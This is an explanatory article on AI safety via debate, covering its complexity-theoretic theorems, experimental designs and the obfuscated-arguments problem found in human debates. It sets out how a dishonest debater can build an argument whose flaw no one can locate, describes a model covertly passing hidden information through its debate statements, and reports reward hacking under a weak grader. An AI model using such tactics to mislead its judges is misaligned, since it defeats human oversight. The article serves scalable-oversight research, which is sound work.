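# Debate experiments with humans and language models as tests of the complexity-theoretic case for debate

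## What debate is and how it is tested

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer, or even check, without help. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which side has the better case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* and supported it with an argument from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Their argument suggests that a judge of modest ability can reach correct verdicts on very hard questions if the debaters play well. Theorists have since refined the mathematics, and other researchers have staged debates with people and with language models and counted how often the judge was right.

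### The missing training signal

Developers train a language model (an AI system that produces text) in part by reinforcement learning. The model gives answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When people give the scores, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores are the training signal, so if the scorer cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely sounds correct, training rewards both equally.

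People can supervise some tasks by demonstrating them. A person can label photographs, for example, and a model can learn to imitate the labels. Nobody can demonstrate a robot's backflip, but anyone who watches one can say whether it was good. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where the supervisor cannot judge the result either, because it is too complicated or has a flaw too subtle to notice. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, which a reader who does not understand the science cannot grade. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight.

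A poor signal can also do harm, because training reinforces whatever raises the model's score, including errors the scorer misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the only grader. The model's scores kept rising, but its share of correct answers peaked early and then fell.

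### The game

Debate is meant to repair the signal by giving the judge a second expert with a motive to find fault with the first. In this zero-sum game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Finally, the judge reads the exchange and names a winner.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. At this point a judge would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply instead of surveying everything there is to know about Alaska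 and Bali, and a debater who abandons that line (by switching to Hawaii, say) loses.

In debate training, the judge's verdict determines each debater's reward. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge model voted eight times on each exchange; if six votes went to the debater who had proposed a solution, that debater received 0.75 and its critic 0.25. A developer can train copies of one model against each other in this way over many questions. After training, the developer no longer needs to stage debates, because a model trained against an opponent should open with an answer that survives attack.

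The case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their informal trials with people show why this might be true. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that was hidden from the judge, and each could reveal one pixel. Suppose the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The dishonest player, who claims the photograph shows a dog, has to call the green patch something else, perhaps a blade of grass. The honest player can then point out that a blade of grass should also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie has to fit the facts around it, and the dispute narrows until a single pixel settles it. If lying is a losing strategy, then at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

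The claim is empirical, and Irving and colleagues listed ways it might fail. Judges may stick to what they already believe or lose track of a long exchange. Human debates reported in 2020 revealed another problem, the obfuscated argument, which has a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experimenters instead assign the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. This is artificial, but it makes one debater honest and the other dishonest, so experimenters can count how often the honest one wins.

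### Five classes of problem

The theoretical case for debate uses terms from complexity theory that describe how the work needed to solve a problem grows with n, the length of the problem's statement. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, or around 10,000 steps for two 100-digit numbers. A method that took 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰ steps when n is 100. Growth like n² or n³ is called polynomial and growth like 2ⁿ is called exponential. Theorists treat problems that can be solved in polynomial time as feasible and those that need exponential time as infeasible. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that this convention has absurd cases, since n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ counts as polynomial, but defends it as a good guide to what computers can do in practice.

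**P** is the class of problems, such as multiplication, that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In debate theory, P is roughly the class of problems the judge can solve alone.

**NP** contains the problems for which someone who knows the answer can write a proof that a reader can check in polynomial time. A large Sudoku may take a very long search to solve, but a completed grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, and a reader can check it by looking along each row, column and box. Nearly all theorists assume that NP is larger than P. Aaronson compares the alternative to a world in which anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

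In the complexity class **MA**, the reader of a proof can use randomness. The letters stand for Merlin, who is all-powerful but untrustworthy, and Arthur, whom he wants to convince. Merlin hands over a written proof, and Arthur then tosses coins to decide what to check. Similarly, an auditor might receive the finished accounts and then pick random entries to compare with receipts, so the bookkeeper cannot arrange the errors to avoid the checks. If a claim is true, some proof must pass with probability at least two-thirds; if it is false, no proof may pass with probability more than one-third. Repeating the check makes the chance of a mistake as small as Arthur likes. Spot checks are useful only if a false proof must contain errors in many places, so much of the skill lies in choosing the form of the proof.

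**PSPACE** is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The standard example is deciding which player can force a win in a game of many moves, such as Go with a limit on the number of turns. A computer can play out every possible game one at a time, reusing the same memory, so it needs room for only a single game but perhaps an exponential amount of time. The limit on turns can affect which class a game belongs to. *Computational Complexity Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the class EXP (exponential time), which contains PSPACE, for chess on an n-by-n board without such a limit.

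The complexity-theoretic case for debate began with an observation about games. A novice cannot evaluate a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any person. But the novice can have a second copy of the program answer the move, let the two copies finish the game, and count the score. One game between strong players is evidence about a whole tree of possible games that is too large for anyone to read through. Irving and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem that matches debate with PSPACE.

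**NEXP** is like NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. For example, can ten kinds of patterned tile cover a square floor, with the patterns matching at every edge, if the number of tiles along each side has thirty digits? The question fits on a postcard, but the proof would be a complete layout, with at least 10⁵⁸ tiles to inspect.

Each of these classes contains the ones before it. Theorists expect most of them to include problems that the previous class does not, though many think that MA equals NP.

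A complexity class describes an unlimited family of questions, usually by its hardest cases. Mole (2025) points out in *Computational Complexity* that a computer can handle any fixed set of cases by looking the answers up in a table, so success on those cases is little evidence of how hard the problem is in general. A set of a few hundred exam questions therefore has no complexity class, and finding questions that people get wrong is not enough to test a theorem about PSPACE.

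### How experimenters score a debate

A typical experiment offers the judge a question with two answers, one of which the researchers know to be correct. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks that answer, and guessing gives 50%. To see whether the debate added anything, researchers can compare this accuracy with that of the same judge answering alone. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested the judge alone both with and without the article on tasks that involve one. If debate helps, the judge should score higher after a debate than when answering alone without the article. Matching the judge's score with the article would be a much stronger result.

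The other common comparison is consultancy, introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judge questions a single adviser, who must argue for the correct answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half. The adviser may write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge has as much text to read as in a debate. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one model tries to win approval whether or not it is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

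The half-and-half rule strongly affects judge accuracy. If a judge sides with the adviser in a share *a* of the cases where the adviser is right, and a share *b* of those where the adviser is wrong, accuracy is ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*). A trusting judge who believes the adviser 90% of the time, whether or not the adviser is right, scores exactly 50%. With an adviser who is right 80% of the time, the same judge would score 74% without being any more discerning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Some later studies use open consultancy, in which the adviser defends whichever answer it believes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses it because the adviser, though it has no critic, is not forced to argue for something it would reject.

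All of this requires an answer key, but debate is meant for questions that nobody can answer. Sandwiching is the usual way around this problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which develops an earlier proposal, describes it as placing a model between non-experts, who are worse at the task than the model, and experts, who are better. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the results only at the end. For instance, laypeople might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and clinicians would then grade it. If a method raises non-experts to the level of experts, there is some reason to hope that it would also raise experts above their own level, though this is an extrapolation.

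Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts and plain conversation with a chatbot in place of debate. People with the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. On the exam questions, one of the five participants outperformed the model without help, scoring 84% against 57% for the others. They excluded this person, along with a similar outlier on their second task, because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who lack something that the model has.

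### Lacking information and lacking ability

Experiments differ in what the non-expert judge lacks. In 2018, Irving and colleagues could not yet stage a debate between systems more capable than the judge, so they suggested that they "replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'" by giving the debaters a source that the judge cannot see.

Michael and colleagues built their experiment on that substitution. The question concerns a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which the debaters have read and the judge has not. In each turn a debater may write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software certifies as genuine. In this hidden-text task, the judge may be as intelligent as the debaters but lacks information from the story, which the right quotation can supply.

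In one of their tasks, Elasky and colleagues instead tested debate with an ability gap between the debaters and the judge. All of them see the same logic puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. Working alone, the debater model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and the judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Quotations can't help the judge, because it already sees the whole puzzle. It has to follow an argument about why a proposed grid is right or wrong, while being much worse at such puzzles than the debaters.

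The boundary between gaps in information and gaps in ability is not sharp. In one of Bowman and colleagues' tasks, participants had a full 5,000-word story but only five minutes to use it, so they lacked information because they lacked time. Still, a judge who does well when shown the right passage may do badly when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues argue that experiments should ideally use gaps in ability, because future AI systems are likely to surpass people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in what they have read. Whether the experiments so far support the theoretical case for debate therefore depends on which kind of gap the theorems are about and which kind the experimenters created.

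## What the theorems prove and what they assume

In the main theorem of the 2018 paper, the judge is a computer program that reads a statement, runs in polynomial time and outputs true or false. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a judge of this kind for which optimal play in the debate game gives the correct answer. The debaters may use any amount of computing power.

Without debaters, a polynomial-time judge can handle only problems in P. If one AI system proposes answers with supporting evidence and the judge checks them, the judge can handle problems in NP. Letting a second system reply once extends this to the next level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further reply adds another level. The number of turns has to grow with the length of the question to cover all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues matched P with training a system to imitate human answers,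 and NP with reinforcement learning from human scores.

### A debate about a formula

The proof uses logical formulas whose variables can each be 0 or 1. Here is a small one, in which ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every":

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x = 1 or y = 1) and z ≠ y

Alice says the formula is true and Bob says it is false. They choose values for the variables from left to right. Alice chooses x and z, because those variables come with "there is", and Bob chooses y. The judge then puts the three values into the part after the colon and checks whether it holds.

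Alice starts with x = 1, which satisfies the requirement in brackets whatever Bob does. Bob chooses y = 0, and Alice answers z = 1. The judge checks that x or y is 1 and that z and y differ, and Alice wins. If Bob had chosen y = 1, Alice would have answered z = 0. The formula is true, so Alice can win against any reply.

Alice can still lose if she plays badly. If she opens with x = 0, Bob chooses y = 0, the bracket fails, and she loses whatever z she chooses. The order of the moves also matters. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could copy her value, and the formula would be false.

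The judge looks only at the final position and doesn't have to evaluate the moves. Each move removes one variable and leaves a shorter claim. When the current claim is true, at least one of Alice's choices leaves a true claim if it is her move, and all of Bob's choices do if it is his. When the current claim is false, at least one of Bob's choices leaves a false claim on his move, and all of Alice's do on hers. The debater on the right side can therefore preserve the truth or falsity of the original claim until no choices remain, and the judge can then check the result with simple arithmetic. Checking final positions at random would be a poor substitute for debate, because only three of the eight in the example satisfy the formula, even though the original claim is true. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ final positions, but a debate takes 100 moves and ends in one calculation.

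The game covers all of PSPACE because a computer can translate any PSPACE problem into a formula of this type in polynomial time, which is a standard textbook result. The translation relies mainly on repeated halving. Suppose a program uses little memory but runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and Alice claims that it ends with the answer "yes". She writes down what is in the program's memory at the halfway point, which is short enough to write. Bob says which half of the run he disputes. Alice does the same for the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. Alice's midpoints correspond to the "there is" variables in the formula, and Bob's choices correspond to the "for every" variables. Debates of this kind cannot go beyond PSPACE, for the same reason that Go with a limit on turns cannot.

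Irving and colleagues also applied halving to counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her count, and she says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Four is correct, so Bob disputes the three. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She assigns one to the pair 12 and 13 and one to the pair 14 and 15, and Bob disputes the last pair. She then has to call either 14 or 15 prime, and the judge finds that it isn't. The judge has added some small numbers and tested one number for primality. For all numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 splits instead of four.

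The mathematics is older than the proposal to train AI systems through debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) says the idea of all-powerful players persuading a polynomial-time judge goes back to Chandra and others (1981). *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) cites a result for weaker judges, which cannot toss coins and whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If all the moves are public, debates before such a judge decide only problems in P.

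How much debate adds also depends on unproved separations between complexity classes. P ≠ NP was still open in late November 2026, when Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96%. If P equaled PSPACE, the debate theorem would still hold, but a polynomial-time judge could solve the same problems without debaters.

### How much the judge has to read

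A polynomial-time judge may still have to read far more than a person could. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore study debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that the judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict, no matter how the dishonest debater plays.

Their central argument treats a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. The formula above needs three gates. Gate 1 computes "x or y", gate 2 computes "z differs from y", and gate 3 outputs 1 if both results are 1. If x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1, the correct gate values are 0, 1 and 0.

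Suppose that Alice wants the judge to believe that the output is 1. She has to write down a value for every gate. If she reports gates 1 and 2 honestly and writes 1 for gate 3, that value does not follow from its inputs. She can hide this by also writing 1 for gate 1, but then gate 1 does not follow from x and y. She can move the error around but cannot get rid of it, because if every gate followed from its inputs the output would be correct. Bob points to a bad gate. The judge reads his pointer, the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks that one piece of logic. If the gate is sound, Alice wins. (Bob can also point to the output gate if Alice's own figures end in an answer against her.)

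In a circuit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name one gate and the judge reads three more to check it, so 23 bits are enough. In general, the bound is the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, plus three, so doubling the size of the computation adds one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then applied the method to the judge's own calculation. In a debate about a PSPACE problem, the judge finishes with a polynomial-time calculation on the transcript. Alice can write out that calculation too, gate by gate, and Bob can point to an error in it, so the judge only has to check one gate. This argument proves half of their main theorem, which is that the problems debate can decide with O(log n) queries, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the judge may also receive advice of polynomial length, which can depend on the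 length of the question but not on the question itself. The proof of the other half uses the fact that a judge who reads so few bits can look in only polynomially many places. The debaters can leave out the rest of the transcript, and the advice is a table of where the judge should look next.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a question a million bits long, for which they say the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But that figure is a lower bound. They prove that the judge must read at least log n bits of an n-bit question (about 20 here) when the answer depends on every bit, and that using randomness could save no more than about three. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's calculation, and is about 43 bits if the calculation takes n² gates. Both figures are tiny compared with a million, so the theorem is still appealing in practice.

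Only the judge's work is reduced. Alice still has to write out the whole computation, and the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes that everyone knows the circuit in advance, so the judge can tell at once which two values a disputed gate depends on. An argument in English doesn't come with a map of its dependencies, so the judge may have to read much of it to find out what a disputed sentence depends on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the logarithmic bound holds when debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between actual language models show the same scaling.

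### Five conditions for a test

An experiment can support the theoretical case for debate only if it reproduces the circumstances in which the theorems apply and have something to add. There are five of these:

1. The question exceeds the judge's ability even with all the evidence in view.
2. The debate narrows to a step that the judge can check.
3. The judge is right about that step.
4. The debaters play close to optimally.
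5. The honest debater has enough computing power to find the flaw in a false argument.

**The question is too hard for the judge to answer alone.** The proof does not need this condition, but without it the PSPACE theorem does not show any benefit from debate. The judge in the theorem sees the entire question but can't answer it alone because the computation is too long. In a hidden-text task, the judge can't see the text and may need only the right quotation. The work on query complexity is more relevant to that situation because it also covers easy problems with long inputs. For example, anyone can count the ones in a million-bit string to tell whether their number is odd, but a debate judge could find out by reading fewer than 30 bits.

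**The debate narrows to a step the judge can check.** If the debate stops too early, the judge has to evaluate an unfinished game. Stopping the formula game after three of 100 moves leaves a claim with 97 variables, which the judge is no more able to evaluate than the original. This is why debates with a fixed number of turns stay at a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters could sometimes handle such cases by admitting ignorance. Alice might say that a question cannot be resolved in 100 moves and then play to delay the end. If Bob cannot win in 100 moves, she has justified her answer.

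The theorems assume that the judge is right about the step where the debate ends. A low error rate is not enough, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate to a step the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge of the three-variable formula evaluates seven of the eight final positions correctly, but wrongly rejects the one with x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1. Bob can then win by always choosing y = 0, because Alice has no reply that the judge will accept. The judge gets every well-played debate on this formula wrong, despite being right about 87.5% of positions. Accuracy on randomly chosen steps is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in debates between debaters who know the judge's weaknesses.

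*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops the assumption of an error-free judge in a related setting, where a person questions a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates have to come from each application. The limit on the first rate has to hold however the conversation has gone, since the model's answers influence what the person asks next. This addresses the danger that the model will steer the person, but only by requiring someone to establish those rates for real people.

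**The theorems assume that the debaters play close to optimally.** If they don't, the verdict may reflect their skill more than the truth. Alice lost the debate over a true claim by opening with x = 0, and she could win with a false claim if Bob missed the right reply. Equally skilled debaters may still not be good enough, just as a Go game between two beginners is weak evidence about which side should have won from the opening position.

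**The theorems assume that the honest debater can find the flaw.** They give both debaters unlimited computing power. Without it, Alice would struggle to choose the first value in a formula with 100 variables, because knowing which choice leaves a true claim about the other 99 is nearly as hard as answering the original question. In the prime-counting example, Bob can't tell which half of the range contains the lie without a correct count for at least one half. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10³⁰ steps for 200-bit numbers.

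The difficulty arises when a liar can, with little computation, produce an argument whose flaw would take the honest debater an infeasible amount of work to find. In such cases the 2018 protocol can fail even if the two debaters are equally powerful, as Li and colleagues note. The million-gate circuit is not such a case, because an ordinary laptop could recompute all the gates and find Alice's error. Theorists have since designed other protocols for debaters with limited computing power. More training does not remove the difficulty. It may bring debaters closer to the best play feasible for them, but that play may not include finding the flaw.

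Meeting all five conditions would ensure only that the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that a debater can often win with several different sets of accurate statements, and can choose among them for some other purpose. In their mathematical model, a debater shifts its estimates by amounts too small to make it lose the debate, and so passes the judge information about an unrelated hidden fact. The total information passed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Experiments that score only judge accuracy would not detect this.

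### Reservations in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They inferred that, in principle, the quality of supervision need not limit what people can train AI systems to do. The limit could instead be the capacity of the models and developers' ability to train them. In their conclusion, they named the error-free judge and the all-powerful debaters as simplifications that better theories should address.

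Many of the doubts Irving and colleagues raised concerned the judge. People are prone to belief bias, which means they tend to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. Since a debate follows a single line of argument, an honest reply may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues inferred from the PSPACE result that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but left open whether people are above it. They suggested training judges, selecting better ones or taking a majority vote. A vote would help much less if the judges shared a prejudice than if they made different mistakes.

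Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, Bob defends the lemma, and the dispute narrows until one inference remains. The judge may not know what the terms mean, but might still see that the conclusion follows from three premises that both debaters accept. They expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the judge gets the last step right.

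The prime-counting debate works because the counts for two halves add up to the count for the whole. Some questions may not break down this way. It is less clear how to isolate one decisive step when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence. Randomness causes a related problem. The halving method can check a simulation in which each step determines the next, but if each step includes random noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise, and every step may look plausible even though the final outcome is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate protocol for such cases.

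No practical system can play the debate game optimally, and the paper offers only a hope that near-optimal debaters would also be honest. Training might also cycle. Both debaters could learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so that whichever one starts lying again would beat the other.

Irving and colleagues also warned that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he cannot refute. To prevent this, they proposed using the same model for both sides. They also considered letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which they thought would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute." Bob could then know that Alice was lying but be unable to show the judge where.

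## The human debates that exposed obfuscated arguments

Human debaters ran into this difficulty in the second half of 2019, when a team at OpenAI that included Christiano and Irving staged debates to look for rules under which the honest side would reliably win. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the rules the team arrived at and how earlier ones failed. One failure persisted under every new rule, and Barnes and Christiano named it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

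### Physics puzzles and lay judges

In these debates, people played the part of the AI systems. The debaters knew a good deal of physics and the judges knew little. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for careful reasoning but hardly any calculation. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside is floating in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

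The team had also tried hidden-text tasks, but they preferred physics because it created a real gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. The judge had to cope with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as a person supervising a very capable AI system would.

Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. The debaters also had to understand why their answer was right. A puzzle about slinkies was a problem because videos showed what happens, but nobody on the team could explain why.

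The team first planned a conventional comparison in which debaters would exchange statements of up to 350 characters and workers on the online labour market Mechanical Turk would judge the transcripts. The team would compare the judges' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. The team then used better judges, who could question the debaters, but debates still failed with very able and motivated people who spent about an hour on the task.

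The team then set a demanding target instead. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, and the people involved should feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. This target suited researchers who wanted to change the rules after every failure, but it left the two 2020 reports without a judge accuracy, a count of debates or a win rate for either side.

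The tests became more rigorous in 2020. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes invited people who were good at deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to read the final round. Barnes and Christiano report that judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who might not need the debate.

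### Closing the loopholes

In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid discussing the weak part of the argument. When an honest debater asked how uneven density in the ice would affect the water level, the opponent pretended not to understand and replied with a different question. Judges could not keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

The team responded by structuring the debates. In each round, both debaters write two to four claims supporting their position, within a 250-character limit. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument and decides which objections to concede and which to challenge. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate on the last round and reads earlier rounds only for context. This structure is an ordinary-language counterpart to the halving in the formal proofs, and is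 meant to narrow the debate to a step that the judge can check.

A dishonest debater could obey these rules and still mislead by making only true claims that suggested a false conclusion. The honest debater then had no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given what both sides had said in that round. The honest debater could make that question the next topic and explain what was wrong with the implication.

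Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, three of them no greater than 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four. If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one prime between 5 and 10. A dishonest debater can leave the word vague until the opponent objects, then choose whichever meaning avoids the objection. In the physics debates, a debater similarly used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice with its air bubble and sometimes the ice alone.

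AI debaters can be subjected to a remedy that doesn't work on people, which Barnes and colleagues call cross-examination. A developer saves a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about how the debate has gone since, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If it answers consistently, the honest debater knows which claim to attack, and if its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues' human debaters had to imitate this process. When an answer surprised the questioner, the two debaters could go back to the original statement and replay the debate from there.

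Barnes and colleagues also report a proof that questioning saved copies raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. If the program in the halving argument has too much in memory for the judge to read, Alice can only summarize it, and her summary is ambiguous. With saved copies, Bob can ask for any single bit of the memory at any step. A copy has no access to what happened in the debate after it was saved, so it can stay consistent only by answering as if from a fixed table. This commits Alice to an exponentially long record without her having to write it out, and Bob can steer the debate to an error in it.

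The proof assumes that Bob can predict how Alice's copies will answer, which he might be able to do if he is another copy of the same model. Like the 2018 theorem, it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a debater has to coordinate with its own copies while staying unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy.

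If a randomly selected debater chose the topic of the next round, the dishonest one could return to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explains that an honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points for several rounds and regain them on reaching it, whereas a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without ever finding a flaw.

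Debaters also need a way to express uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater reports 98% while the dishonest one reports 99.99%. If the prize goes to whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced the prize with a scoring rule under which debaters do best by reporting their true probabilities. Under a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, a net loss of more than 8 points over 100 such claims.

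These rules help an honest debater show the judge a flaw, but they are of little use if the debater doesn't know where the flaw is.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

An early example arose when Barnes argued both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that without friction the distances must be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side relied on Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt farther. Barnes and colleagues report that Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not point to the flaw.

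Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as one whose conclusion both debaters know to be wrong, and which has three properties:

1. A small number of flawed steps make it invalid.
2. It is so large that no simple way of searching it is likely to find a flaw.
3. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

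They add a condition about sound arguments of similar size. An honest debater might defend one by saying that the opponent would have found any mistake in it. If the judge had good reason to believe this, the opponent's failure to point to a mistake would count in the argument's favour. The problem arises when the honest debater cannot give the judge such a reason.

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to construct an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these two claims in the same way.

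A version in formal logic shows how this hides the flaw. Let F be the false claim that Alice has to defend, and let A be a statement that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false. Alice makes two claims, first that A is true, and second that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logic conventionally counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. Bob knows that one of the two claims is wrong but has only an even chance of picking it.

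Alice can split each claim again using a new statement that nobody can settle. That gives four claims, then eight, with exactly one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each equally likely to be the false one, and Alice doesn't know which it is either.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks k steps at random finds the flaw with probability k/1,000. The judge has a 5% chance of finding it with 50 checks and needs 900 checks for a 90% chance. If a debate ends at a single step and the debater who chooses that step is guessing, the debate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw.

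A sound argument of the same length looks almost the same to the judge as a flawed one. One debater says it can be trusted, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere but cannot say where. The sound argument passes all fifty checks, but so do 95% of the flawed ones. A judge who was initially 50% confident that the argument was sound should therefore be only about 51% confident after fifty successful checks.

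A long argument is hard to spot-check when a few wrong steps can make it fail. If an argument of 1,000 steps could fail only when at least 100 of them were wrong, 44 random checks would catch a bad one about 99% of the time. Arguments that aren't chains of deductions can also be fragile. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 do, a single misclassified paper among the 50 overturns the majority, so Bob has to check them all.

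A small lie can also disappear as a debate narrows. In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the error. Barnes and colleagues instead imagine debaters who can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate over longer ones. Suppose both happen to know the total for one long range, and Alice overstates it by eight. She spreads the excess over the two halves, where it is too small for Bob's estimates to detect. Each time he chooses a half at random, he leaves about half of the excess behind. After ten splits, the chance that the disputed part contains any error is less than 1%.

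### Does RSA-2048 have prime factors?

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. Computers can quickly prove that such a number is not prime, but finding its factors is much harder. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports using the AI model Claude to factor a 270-digit number from the same series in September 2026. In *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, Paganini (2026) reports that at the end of November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, though no public evidence supported it.

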